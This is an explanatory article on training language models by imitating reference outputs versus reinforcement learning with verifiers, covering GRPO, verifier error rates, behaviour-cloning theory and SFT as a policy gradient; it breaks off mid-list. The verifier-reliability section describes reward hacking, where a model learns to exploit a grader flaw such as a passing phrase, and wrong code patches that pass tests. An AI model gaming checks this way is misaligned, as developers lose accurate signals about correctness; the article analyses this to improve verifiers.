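# Training on reliable rewards or verification versus imitating reference outputs

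## The two training signals: matching a reference and passing a check

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then adapts it to particular uses, such as solving mathematical problems or writing code. Post-training needs a signal, a quantity that determines which way to adjust the parameters.

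Two kinds of training signal are common. One comes from a reference output, an answer the model is trained to reproduce. A person, a stronger model or a search procedure may have written it. The other comes from a verifier, a procedure that judges whether an output is correct without needing it to match a reference word for word. For example, the rules of chess determine who won a game, a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a short program can compare the last line of a calculation with the right number. A verifier is most useful where recognising a good output is much easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap.

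Training on reference outputs is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for language models. Training on verdicts is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, receives scores, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for post-training, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the case where the scores come from a verifier. The recipe kept the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced its reward model, a trained network that scores outputs by predicting how good they are, with a checking function. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that RLVR underpinned most open reasoning models by 2026.

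### Two objectives and one example

Both kinds of training change the probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a policy, a rule that assigns these probabilities. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the question and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1. In a program that plays Go, the policy gives probabilities to moves instead.

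Imitation raises the probability of the reference output. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is

loss = −log(probability of the reference output).

The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the reference and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which is the average score the model would receive if it answered the question very many times:

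expected reward = sum over all outputs of (probability of the output × its score).

If a verifier always gives 1 to correct outputs and 0 to incorrect ones, the expected reward is the probability that the model answers correctly.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77, and a verifier can extract the final number from the model's text and compare it with 77. Suppose the reference solution adds the primes from left to right. A different solution pairs them up (3 with 17, 7 with 13, 11 with 19), adds the leftover 2 and 5, and also reaches 77. Suppose the model gives probability 0.1 to the reference solution, 0.6 to the pairing solution and 0.3 to wrong answers. (This is a simplification, since a real model spreads its probability over countless phrasings.) The imitation loss is −ln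 0.1 ≈ 2.30, and the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7.

Training on each of the two numbers changes the same model differently. This example assumes the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable value per output, converted to probabilities by the standard softmax formula. A step that reduces the imitation loss changes the three values in the proportions +0.9 for the reference solution, −0.6 for the pairing solution and −0.3 for the wrong answers. The pairing solution is correct, but its value falls twice as much as that of the wrong answers because the model had given it more probability. A step that raises the expected reward changes the same values in the proportions +0.03, +0.18 and −0.21. Both correct solutions go up, and the pairing solution, which already had the higher probability, gains more.

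The two objectives can also rank models in opposite orders. A model that gives 0.001 to the reference solution and 0.999 to the pairing solution has a loss of 6.91 and is almost never wrong. A model that gives 0.4 to the reference and 0.6 to wrong answers has a loss of only 0.92 but is wrong 60% of the time. The two objectives favour the same models when the reference is the only acceptable output, but when many outputs are acceptable, the loss counts all of them except the reference as errors.

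*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically that the average SFT update equals an RL update whose reward is zero for any output that differs from the reference and one divided by the output's current probability for an exact match. In the example, the reference solution would get a reward of 10 and the pairing solution would get zero. If the model gave the reference a probability of 0.001, the reward would be 1,000. Imitation therefore amounts to reinforcement learning with a verifier that accepts only one string and gives it a larger reward the less likely the model is to write it.

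Despite this identity, the two methods differ in practice. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct output only after the model has produced it, so RLVR depends on coverage, the probability that the starting model already gives to correct outputs. SFT does not depend on coverage in this way because it supplies the reference directly, so it can teach an answer that the model would not have written in a million attempts. SFT also supplies a target at every token of the answer, while a verifier typically returns one number for the whole answer.

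A verifier may still need some reference material. The checker in the primes example has an answer key, the number 77, but does not constrain the reasoning that leads to it. Code can be checked without an answer key. Lambert's second example asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the verifier runs the submitted function and tests whether it returns 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10. Any program that passes all the tests earns a reward of 1, however it is written. The name RLVR prevailed over an earlier candidate, "RL with Ground Truth rewards", because many tasks can be checked but have no single true answer. An explanation of opportunity cost in economics has neither a check nor a single true answer. Developers use a reward model for such outputs because their clarity and helpfulness are matters of judgement.

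### GRPO step by step

The expected reward is a sum over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it directly, and training estimates it from samples instead. The common algorithm for this in RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, made popular. For one question, it works as follows.

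1. The current model answers the question several times. Take a group of eight answers.
2. The verifier scores each answer. Suppose two are correct and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0.
3. The algorithm computes the group's mean score, 2/8 = 0.25, and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores differ. For scores of 0 and 1 this is √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433.
4. Each answer receives an advantage, its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73. A wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
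5. Every token of an answer takes on that answer's advantage. The parameters then shift to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

The updated model answers the next batch of questions, and the cycle repeats. Subtracting the mean compares each answer's score with the rest of its group, so a correct answer earns a larger positive advantage on a question the model usually fails than on an easy one. The positive and negative advantages in a group cancel out. For example, two answers at +1.73 total about 3.46, and six at −0.58 total about −3.46. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the expected score with a second network about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory that network would need.

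Step 5 is crude because it gives every token in an answer the same value. If a correct solution contains a mistake that the model later fixed, the tokens of that mistake still get +1.73. The algorithm relies on large numbers of samples to correct for this, since a mistake should appear more often in answers that fail.

Two other parts of GRPO limit how far a single batch can move the model. Clipping compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. If the limit is 20%, for example, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it has become 1.2 times as likely. GRPO also penalizes the distance between the current model and a frozen earlier copy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Lambert notes that many developers switch this penalty off when the rewards are verifiable.

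When all eight answers get the same score, whether all are right or all are wrong, the mean equals every score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent and calculate how often they occur. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of eight is silent with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. At a success rate of 5%, that probability is 66%, and nearly all silent groups have no correct answer. The model's pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, is therefore 34%. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

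Bay and Yearick also prove that, for scores of 0 and 1, the size of the whole update is proportional to their standard deviation. The update points from the average wrong answer towards the average correct one, and its multiplier is 0.5 for a group with four correct answers out of eight, 0.433 for two and 0.33 for one. The model therefore learns most from questions it gets right about half the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Without the division, the multiplier would be the square of the standard deviation, and a group with one correct answer would count for 44% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO.

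Researchers disagree about which weighting is better. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats dividing by the standard deviation as a bias and removes it in a variant called Dr. GRPO. The variant also stops dividing each answer's contribution by its length, because that division penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. In the paper's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers became substantially shorter. Lambert points out that dropping the standard deviation gives less weight to questions with only one or two successes among many failures, which may be the most instructive ones. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples more questions to replace them. None of these changes helps with a question that the model never answers correctly.

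### What makes a verifier reliable

Real verifiers make mistakes, unlike the one assumed so far. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the verifier used in training from a hypothetical perfect one, which is often too expensive or impossible to build. A false acceptance (false positive) occurs when the training verifier passes an output that the perfect one would fail. A false rejection (false negative) occurs when it fails an output that the perfect one would pass. Reliability has three parts: few false acceptances, few false rejections, and resistance to a model that training has optimised against the verifier.

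In the group of eight, if the verifier rejects one of the two correct answers, perhaps because it is written as "1/2" and the key has "0.5", that answer's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and training discourages a correct solution. If the verifier instead accepts both correct answers and one wrong answer, all three get an advantage of +1.29, so training encourages the wrong answer as much as the correct ones.

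Verifiers commonly reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, and which error is more common depends on the kind of verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer but recognise only 86% to 93% of correct ones on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. Much of this loss comes from how the checkers are configured. Four setups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. Tests for code tend to accept wrong solutions instead. An attacker program that could try repeatedly found a patch known to be incorrect that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Language models that act as judges also tend to accept wrong answers. In one measurement on competition mathematics,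 such a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Even with a formal proof checker, the strictest kind of verifier, the formal statement may not express the problem its author intended.

When a verifier's errors are random, its two error rates determine the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers. A verifier that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones gives correct answers 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. In general, the gap is one minus the sum of the two error rates. It scales the learning signal, and the scaling is exact if the algorithm subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. As long as the gap is positive, training still pushes towards correct answers on average, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If the gap is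 zero, the model learns nothing about correctness from the reward, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

This calculation fails when errors follow a pattern, which is why the third property matters. An error rate is an average over a set of outputs, and training changes that set. If a verifier passes any answer containing a certain phrase, and a model uses the phrase in one wrong answer out of a thousand, the rate of false acceptances is only 0.1%. But when an answer with the phrase is the only one to pass in a group of eight, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. Training then makes the phrase more common, and the error rate rises. Scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. Egashira and colleagues call errors that follow a pattern systematic because, unlike random errors, they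 depend on a feature of the output that a model can learn to produce or avoid. In their experiments with deliberately faulty graders, performance could collapse completely even when the initial rate of false acceptances was very low.

Testing a verifier once on a fixed set of answers therefore cannot establish the third property. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no access to reference answers and caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but 17% of a strong model's. This is indirect evidence about training because the measurement did not involve reinforcement learning, but a model in training also gets stronger. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. They also prove that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect wrong answers the verifier accepts, since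 these get the same score as correct ones. They propose auditing some of the outputs independently and using the results to correct the training signal.

The developer also chooses what "correct" should mean. Suppose a solution reaches the correct answer, 77, through two errors that cancel. A verifier that compares final answers will pass it, which is right if only the final answer matters but a false acceptance if the developer wanted sound reasoning.

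### Who produces the outputs, and what judges them

SFT and RLVR differ both in where the training outputs come from and in how they are judged, and discussions often conflate these differences. SFT usually trains on outputs from outside the model and counts each as right because it is the reference, while RLVR trains on the model's own outputs, which a verifier judges. If RLVR does better on some task, the cause may be the verifier or the model's practice on its own attempts.

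*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) distinguishes the source of the training contexts from the source of the training signal. Outputs the model in training has just sampled are on-policy data, and outputs from anywhere else, including a much earlier version of the same model, are off-policy. On-policy data matter because a model's next token depends on what it has already written, and a model trained only on flawless solutions has had no practice continuing from its own mistakes. Off-policy data, however, can contain things the model would never have tried.

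The main methods combine the answers to the two questions in different ways.

| Method | Who produces the training outputs | What judges them |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People, a stronger model or a search procedure | Nothing further; every reference output counts as right |
| Filtering followed by SFT | A fixed model, which samples several answers per question | A verifier or reward model, which decides which answers to keep |
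| Expert iteration | The latest version of the model, often with the help of search, afresh in each round | A verifier or the search itself, which selects the outputs to imitate |
| Distillation on a teacher's outputs | A stronger model, the teacher | The teacher's choice of tokens, or its probabilities for them |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training | The teacher's probabilities or continuations |
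| RL from a reward model | The model in training | A reward model |
| RLVR | The model in training | A verifier |

Expert iteration means repeatedly producing better outputs by search or filtering and then training the model to imitate them. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from games against itself. The method uses the imitation loss, but its information comes from the search or the check, so it is closer to RLVR than its loss function suggests. It still differs from GRPO in how it treats failures. With the group of eight, expert iteration would discard the six wrong answers and train on the two correct ones, raising their probability, while GRPO would also lower the probability of the six. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly describes filtering a teacher's outputs for success as SFT on a smaller and better dataset, with the teacher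 still choosing what the student sees.

*DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that both questions matter. It reports two runs that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on answers that had passed a correctness check. In one run the answers came from the model as it stood before this training, and in the other they came from the current model. Both runs used the same check and loss. Their results were close at first, but the run with fresh answers later pulled clearly ahead, as one would expect once the model had moved away from its starting point. GRPO did better than either, but that comparison is harder to interpret because this early version of GRPO took its scores from a reward model trained on the correctness checks. It could penalise failures, which the filtered runs could not, and give some answers more credit than others.

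Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. The teacher can judge the text whether it or the student writes it. In the ordinary form, the student copies text that the teacher wrote. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covers the on-policy form, in which the student writes and the teacher gives guidance on what the student has written. Nie ran a small test of the on-policy form with a teacher that excessive fine-tuning had damaged. The teacher solved 42.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the student, with no other source of supervision, solved 46.6%. The result suggests that a student working from its own attempts need not inherit all of its teacher's faults. But the original model had scored 44.8% before any of this training, so the gain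 was under two percentage points, on one model of 0.6 billion parameters.

A single pipeline can also use both signals in sequence. DeepSeek trained smaller models only to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained using a check on its final answers. Reference outputs may therefore reflect earlier training with a verifier, so a comparison between imitation and verification has to specify where the references came from.

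## Theory of imitation: when copying reference outputs fails

Imitation can produce a poor model even when every reference output is correct. Much of the theory about how this happens comes from robotics, where researchers call imitation "behaviour cloning" and describe a "learner" copying an "expert" or "demonstrator". At each step, the learner is in some state and picks an action. For a self-driving car, the state might be the camera image and the action a turn of the wheel. For a language model, the state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token.

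### Mistakes that compound

Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The recordings show the car only near the middle of its lane. If the program steers badly once, the car drifts towards the edge, where the program has no examples to follow, so it is more likely to steer badly again.

Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on this damage, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) built on it. If the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then over T steps the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound is quadratic in T because the learner can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and a mistake can affect that step and every later one.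 The bound is tight because on some tasks the extra penalty does grow in proportion to T².

If ε = 0.001 and a learner never recovers, so that every step from its first mistake onwards has a cost of 1, its expected extra cost over 100 steps is 4.9, against a bound of 10. Over 200 steps it is 18.8, nearly four times as much for a task twice as long. If each mistake added a cost of 1 only at the step where it happened, the expected extra cost would be 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

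Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the states the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let this policy act, and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

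DAgger ends by keeping the policy that does best on a validation test. Its benefit depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most uTε over T steps. If the expert can bring the car back to the middle of the lane at a total cost of 3, the bound for 100 steps is 0.3 instead of 10. If the mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T. DAgger finds a policy that meets the uTε bound, up to an added constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. In this guarantee, ε is the error of the best available policy on the collected states, so the method also needs a policy that can fit the expert's advice.

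DAgger is still imitation, since it uses no reward. It requires an expert who is available throughout training. Human experts are expensive, but a stronger language model can serve as the expert instead, as in on-policy distillation.

### When the task length drops out

Researchers long took the quadratic bound as a reason to distrust plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed whole attempts under the logarithmic loss already used to train language models, and showed that much of the quadratic penalty comes from analysing mistakes one step at a time.

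Their argument is simplest for a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same state. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they pass through the same states. The probability that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is acting. If the total reward for the task is at most R, the learner loses at most R times that probability. With enough demonstrations the logarithmic loss makes the probability small, and the resulting bound does not contain the length of the task:

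shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2 × number of policies / δ) / n.

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, the policies are those the learner can choose from, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With R = 1, a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.014. The learner therefore succeeds at most 1.4 percentage points less often than the expert, whether the task takes 100 steps or 100,000.

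This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell. Their bound holds the error per step fixed as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. A longer demonstration contains more examples, so the error per step can fall as the length rises. The result does need several conditions:

- The learner's set of policies includes the expert's own policy, a condition called realizability.
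- The same parameters serve every step. With a separate policy for each step, the logarithm in the bound grows with the length, and a factor of T comes back.
- The total reward stays bounded. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length.
- The expert is deterministic. With an expert who varies, the shortfall generally shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. If every step also earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

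Most of this carries over to language models. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, applies the same parameters at every token, and a single grade for the finished answer keeps R at 1. People and teacher models vary their wording, so the slower 1/√n rate applies, but the bound still doesn't depend directly on length. Realizability is more doubtful, because a small model may be unable to represent the behaviour of a large one. The bound is informative about how errors scale, but it is useless for predicting their actual size in a large network, because a billion 32-bit parameters give a logarithm of about 22 billion.

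Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training imitators on tasks of different lengths. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably increase the shortfall. In a small language task, where a transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow with length. They explain this by saying that longer sequences require a more complex expert, which is harder to learn. A rough measure of the expert network's complexity also rose with length, but this correlation does not rule out other causes.

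They also proved that, under the same conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on plain imitation for every set of policies. Task length may therefore explain less of DAgger's success in robotics than the method's original analysis suggested.

### Many correct answers

The primes example had two correct solutions, and imitation made one of them less likely. This does little harm on a question the model has seen, if it learns to give the reference solution reliably. On a new question, the model has to rely on what it inferred from the demonstrations.

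*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two assumptions about what the learner knows in advance. The first is that the demonstrator follows one of a small set of policies. The second is only that one of a small set of rules determines which answers are correct, and the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way. The second assumption is weaker when the demonstrator is always right, because it requires describing what makes an answer correct but not how a particular demonstrator writes answers.

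Standard imitation is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. If the demonstrator belongs to a small known set of policies, this method is essentially as good as any other. If the rules belong to a small known set but the demonstrator does not, it can fail completely. Joshi and colleagues prove this with an example that has only two rules and two possible answers.

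Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under a strict rule only 0 is correct, and under a lenient rule both are. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0, which is also consistent with the lenient rule. A policy that answers 0 on every training question and 1 on every other question obeys the lenient rule. It gives the demonstrations a probability of 1, the highest possible likelihood, but is wrong on every new question. More data does not help if most test questions are new.

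This failure depends on how the learner breaks a tie, because a policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood. One possible repair is to allow only one policy per rule, which picks uniformly at random among the answers the rule accepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can still fail under this restriction, even without a tie. Suppose there is one question with 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts 11 of them and a false rule accepts 10, with one answer in common. If the demonstrator always gives this common answer, the policy for the false rule assigns it a probability of 1/10 and the policy for the true rule assigns it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule, and the resulting policy is right only 10% of the time, however many demonstrations it has seen.

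Their alternative learner keeps a weight for every rule, starting at 1, and handles each question as follows.

1. It gives the answer with the greatest total weight of rules that accept it.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer, but receives no verdict on its own.
3. It discards every rule that rejects the demonstrator's answer. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's, and leaves the other weights alone.

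This works because the total weight of the rules never exceeds their original number. The learner chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules it doubles never weigh more in total than the rules it discards. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so after M mistakes that weight is 2 to the power M. It can't exceed the total, so M is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, while a simple majority vote among the surviving rules, without the doubling, can make more than 500.

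In both examples above, this learner is right from the start because it prefers an answer that all the surviving rules accept. But nobody could run it as written on a large network, since it would need a separate weight for every possible setting of the parameters. The failures are also worst cases. A pretrained language model does not choose arbitrarily among policies that fit the data equally well, and its existing knowledge may steer it towards sensible answers on new questions. The theorems therefore show that correct demonstrations and a low loss do not guarantee correct answers, but they do not show how often ordinary SFT fails for this reason.

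Developers could also supply several reference answers per question, but even three are a tiny sample of all the correct ones. *ProFit* (2026) reports that training on three answers sometimes improved performance but was unstable and stalled on complex tasks.

### References without mistakes

A polished solution usually omits failed attempts. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, study what a model misses when it trains only on such solutions. They represent reasoning as a walk through a graph. One edge leads from the starting node to a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K "diamonds" (pairs of nodes joined by L parallel edges) that leads to a dead end, called a leaf. The task is to reach one particular leaf.

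The policy picks its next edge using only its current edge and direction of travel, so its choice at the fork can't depend on which leaf is the target. After pretraining, it chooses with equal probability among all the edges at each node, including the one it just used.

SFT then trains this policy on the shortest paths from the start to the leaves. Wei and Kim prove that the probability of continuing forward approaches 1 everywhere. The policy's probabilities on the way back from a leaf do not change, because the shortest paths never include a return.

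When this policy enters a wrong branch, it goes straight to the leaf and then has great difficulty getting out. To pass back through a diamond, it must make two correct choices. At the far node, it must take one of the L edges across the diamond, with probability L/(L + 1). At the near node, it must take the single edge that leads on towards the fork instead of one of the L edges back across, with probability 1/(L + 1). With L = 5, it passes one diamond with probability 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. If it turns back towards the leaf, its forward training takes it all the way there again. With 15 diamonds in a branch, the chance of getting out on any one attempt is about one in seven trillion. Each extra diamond multiplies the expected number of attempts by (L + 1)²/L, which is close to L when L is large. Wei and Kim give the expected time to reach the target as of order W × L^K.

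After RLVR, the expected time is only of order W × K. The trained policy keeps moving in its current direction, so it walks into a wrong branch, comes straight back out and tries again. In the paper's simulation with 15 branches, 15 diamonds per branch and L = 5, the average time settled at 900 steps.

The difference comes from the wrong turns in the RLVR model's own attempts. With 15 branches, its first guess is wrong 14 times out of 15, so it gets a lot of practice returning from a leaf. Each attempt scores 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step. In the analysis, each attempt continues until it reaches the target, so the verifier always gives the same result and only the length penalty distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. The negative examples are therefore long detours within attempts that eventually succeed. Wei and Kim expect the same outcome if the penalty is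 replaced by a step limit, which would make long detours count as failures, but they do not prove this.

Early in training, the update can make backtracking in the middle of a branch less likely. A policy facing backwards there may have turned round before reaching the leaf, in which case going forward can be the better choice. Once the forward moves become reliable, a policy facing backwards has almost certainly come from a wrong leaf, so the update makes backtracking more likely.

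Two further results limit what the theorem implies about imitation. Wei and Kim prove that SFT on the walks of the RLVR-trained policy, which include wrong turns and returns, brings the expected time back to order W × K. The slowdown therefore comes from the choice of references, not from the imitation loss. They also show that if an outside program prevents the policy from using the same edge twice in the same direction, the model trained on shortest paths takes time of order W × K × L, so the exponential gap shrinks to a factor of L. A language model conditions on what it has already written and may avoid repeating itself without such a program. This makes the smaller gap more plausible for real models, though neither result has been proved for them.

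### SFT as a policy gradient

Jiang and colleagues' identity, which presents SFT as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, follows from a short calculation. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive it as follows. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to an output y, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Reinforcement learning follows the policy gradient:

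RL update = sum over all y of π(y) × reward(y) × ∇log π(y).

The SFT update for a reference y* is just ∇log π(y*). Multiplying and dividing it by π(y*), and adding every other output with a weight of zero, gives

SFT update = sum over all y of π(y) × [1/π(y) if y = y*, otherwise 0] × ∇log π(y).

The expression in square brackets takes the place of the reward.

Wu and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that unlikely references cause excessively large gradients and unstable training. So does *GFT* (2026), which contains a similar derivation and describes SFT as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with high variance. An unlikely reference has a large reward, but the sum multiplies it by the reference's probability, and the product is always 1. SFT also computes the update directly from the reference, so it avoids the variance that sampling a rare output would cause.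 In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) calculate how strongly the loss pushes up the score that the model converts into a reference token's probability. For a token with probability p, the push is 1 − p, which is never more than 1.

The identity does explain why SFT pushes hardest on the reference tokens that the model gives the lowest probability, while a reward of 1 for the reference token would barely push on them. SFT raises log p with a push of 1 − p, whereas the reward would raise p itself with a push of p(1 − p). For a token with probability 0.9, the two pushes are almost the same, at 0.1 and 0.09. For a token with probability 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.0099, so SFT pushes a hundred times harder.

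Wu and colleagues turned this into a method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of reducing the weight of unlikely tokens depends on how capable the model already is at the task. It helped considerably on mathematics, where one of their models gave reference tokens an average probability of 0.81 before training. It made almost no difference on medical questions, where the average was about 0.5. On unfamiliar text puzzles, where the average was about 0.01, the standard loss was better.

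A token's low probability does not indicate whether it is a quirk of the demonstrator's style or something the model needs to learn. *PG-SFT* (2026) gives an example from software repair, where a model trained with DFT solved 40 problems and the original model solved 54. DFT had reduced the weight of unlikely tokens in the demonstrations, which included important decisions about what to do next as well as stylistic choices.

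Reweighting tokens also leaves the training states unchanged. As *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out, the model still predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding text rather than its own. No choice of weights could teach Wei and Kim's policy to return from a wrong branch, because the shortest paths contain no return moves.

### Where theory favours imitation

Guarantees for imitation are relative to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator solves 60% of problems, the theorem of Foster and colleagues guarantees that a well-trained learner solves nearly 60%, but it doesn't guarantee more. Imitation is therefore most attractive when a strong demonstrator exists, particularly if the model would almost never find a correct answer by itself. Learning from a strong demonstrator also takes fewer demonstrations. In the analysis by Joshi and colleagues, halving the error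 takes twice as many demonstrations if the demonstrator always gives a best answer, but can take four times as many with a weaker demonstrator.

The demonstrations also need to cover the states the learner will reach. A learner that copies the expert almost perfectly rarely reaches states the expert doesn't, so ordinary demonstrations are enough. A learner that makes more mistakes needs examples of how to recover from them, which the developer can get by consulting the expert during training or by choosing references that contain mistakes and their corrections.

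Finally, the demonstrator must be simple enough for the model to represent. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that when it is not, as when a small model copies a much larger one, errors can compound again even with unlimited demonstrations. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares how two models spread their probability over complete outputs. Next-token training can leave the model at a distance that exceeds the best achievable one by a factor proportional to the length of the output. If the best achievable distance is 0.0001, an output of 1,000 tokens could bring it to around 0.1, ignoring constants.

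Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no loss that sums separate terms for each token can avoid this growth in general. This includes the losses used in methods like DAgger. Another statistical method avoids it but requires too much computation to be practical. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do much better, even for a simplified class of language models.

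Imitating a complex expert can require many demonstrations even in very short tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task where the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the second action can correct any mistake in the first. A learner that has only recordings must copy the complicated pattern, which takes more demonstrations the more complex the pattern is. DAgger can ignore the first action and learn the correction from a few attempts. In a related construction, DAgger also fails, and a learner succeeds quickly only if it finds out how good each possible action is in the states it reaches itself, rather than which action the expert would choose.

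## Theory of verification: what a check adds and what it needs

A verifier measures how good a learner's own attempts are, which imitation alone does not. Where no verifier exists, developers often use reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to human judgements. This usually works better than fitting the policy directly to the same judgements, which is odd, because the reward model cannot contain any information that the judgements lack.

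### Why a detour through a reward model can help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this puzzle for preference data, which consist of pairs of outputs for the same question and a record of which one a person preferred. The two-stage method fits a reward model to the pairs, samples new outputs from the policy and trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The direct method, whose best-known version is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), adjusts the policy until its own probabilities fit the recorded choices. A general theorem called the data processing inequality shows that processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. Sampling from the policy adds none either, because the scores of the new outputs come from a reward model fitted to the old pairs.

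Swamy and colleagues prove in three steps that the two methods return the same policy under idealised conditions. Both methods assume that a person prefers output A to output B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%.

1. Any policy can act as a reward model if the score of an output is the logarithm of its probability. Suppose a policy gives three outputs the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The formula then predicts that people prefer the first output to the second with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%.
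2. Suppose the available reward models are exactly the scores that the available policies produce in this way. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy are then the same problem, so the best reward model is the logarithm of the best policy.
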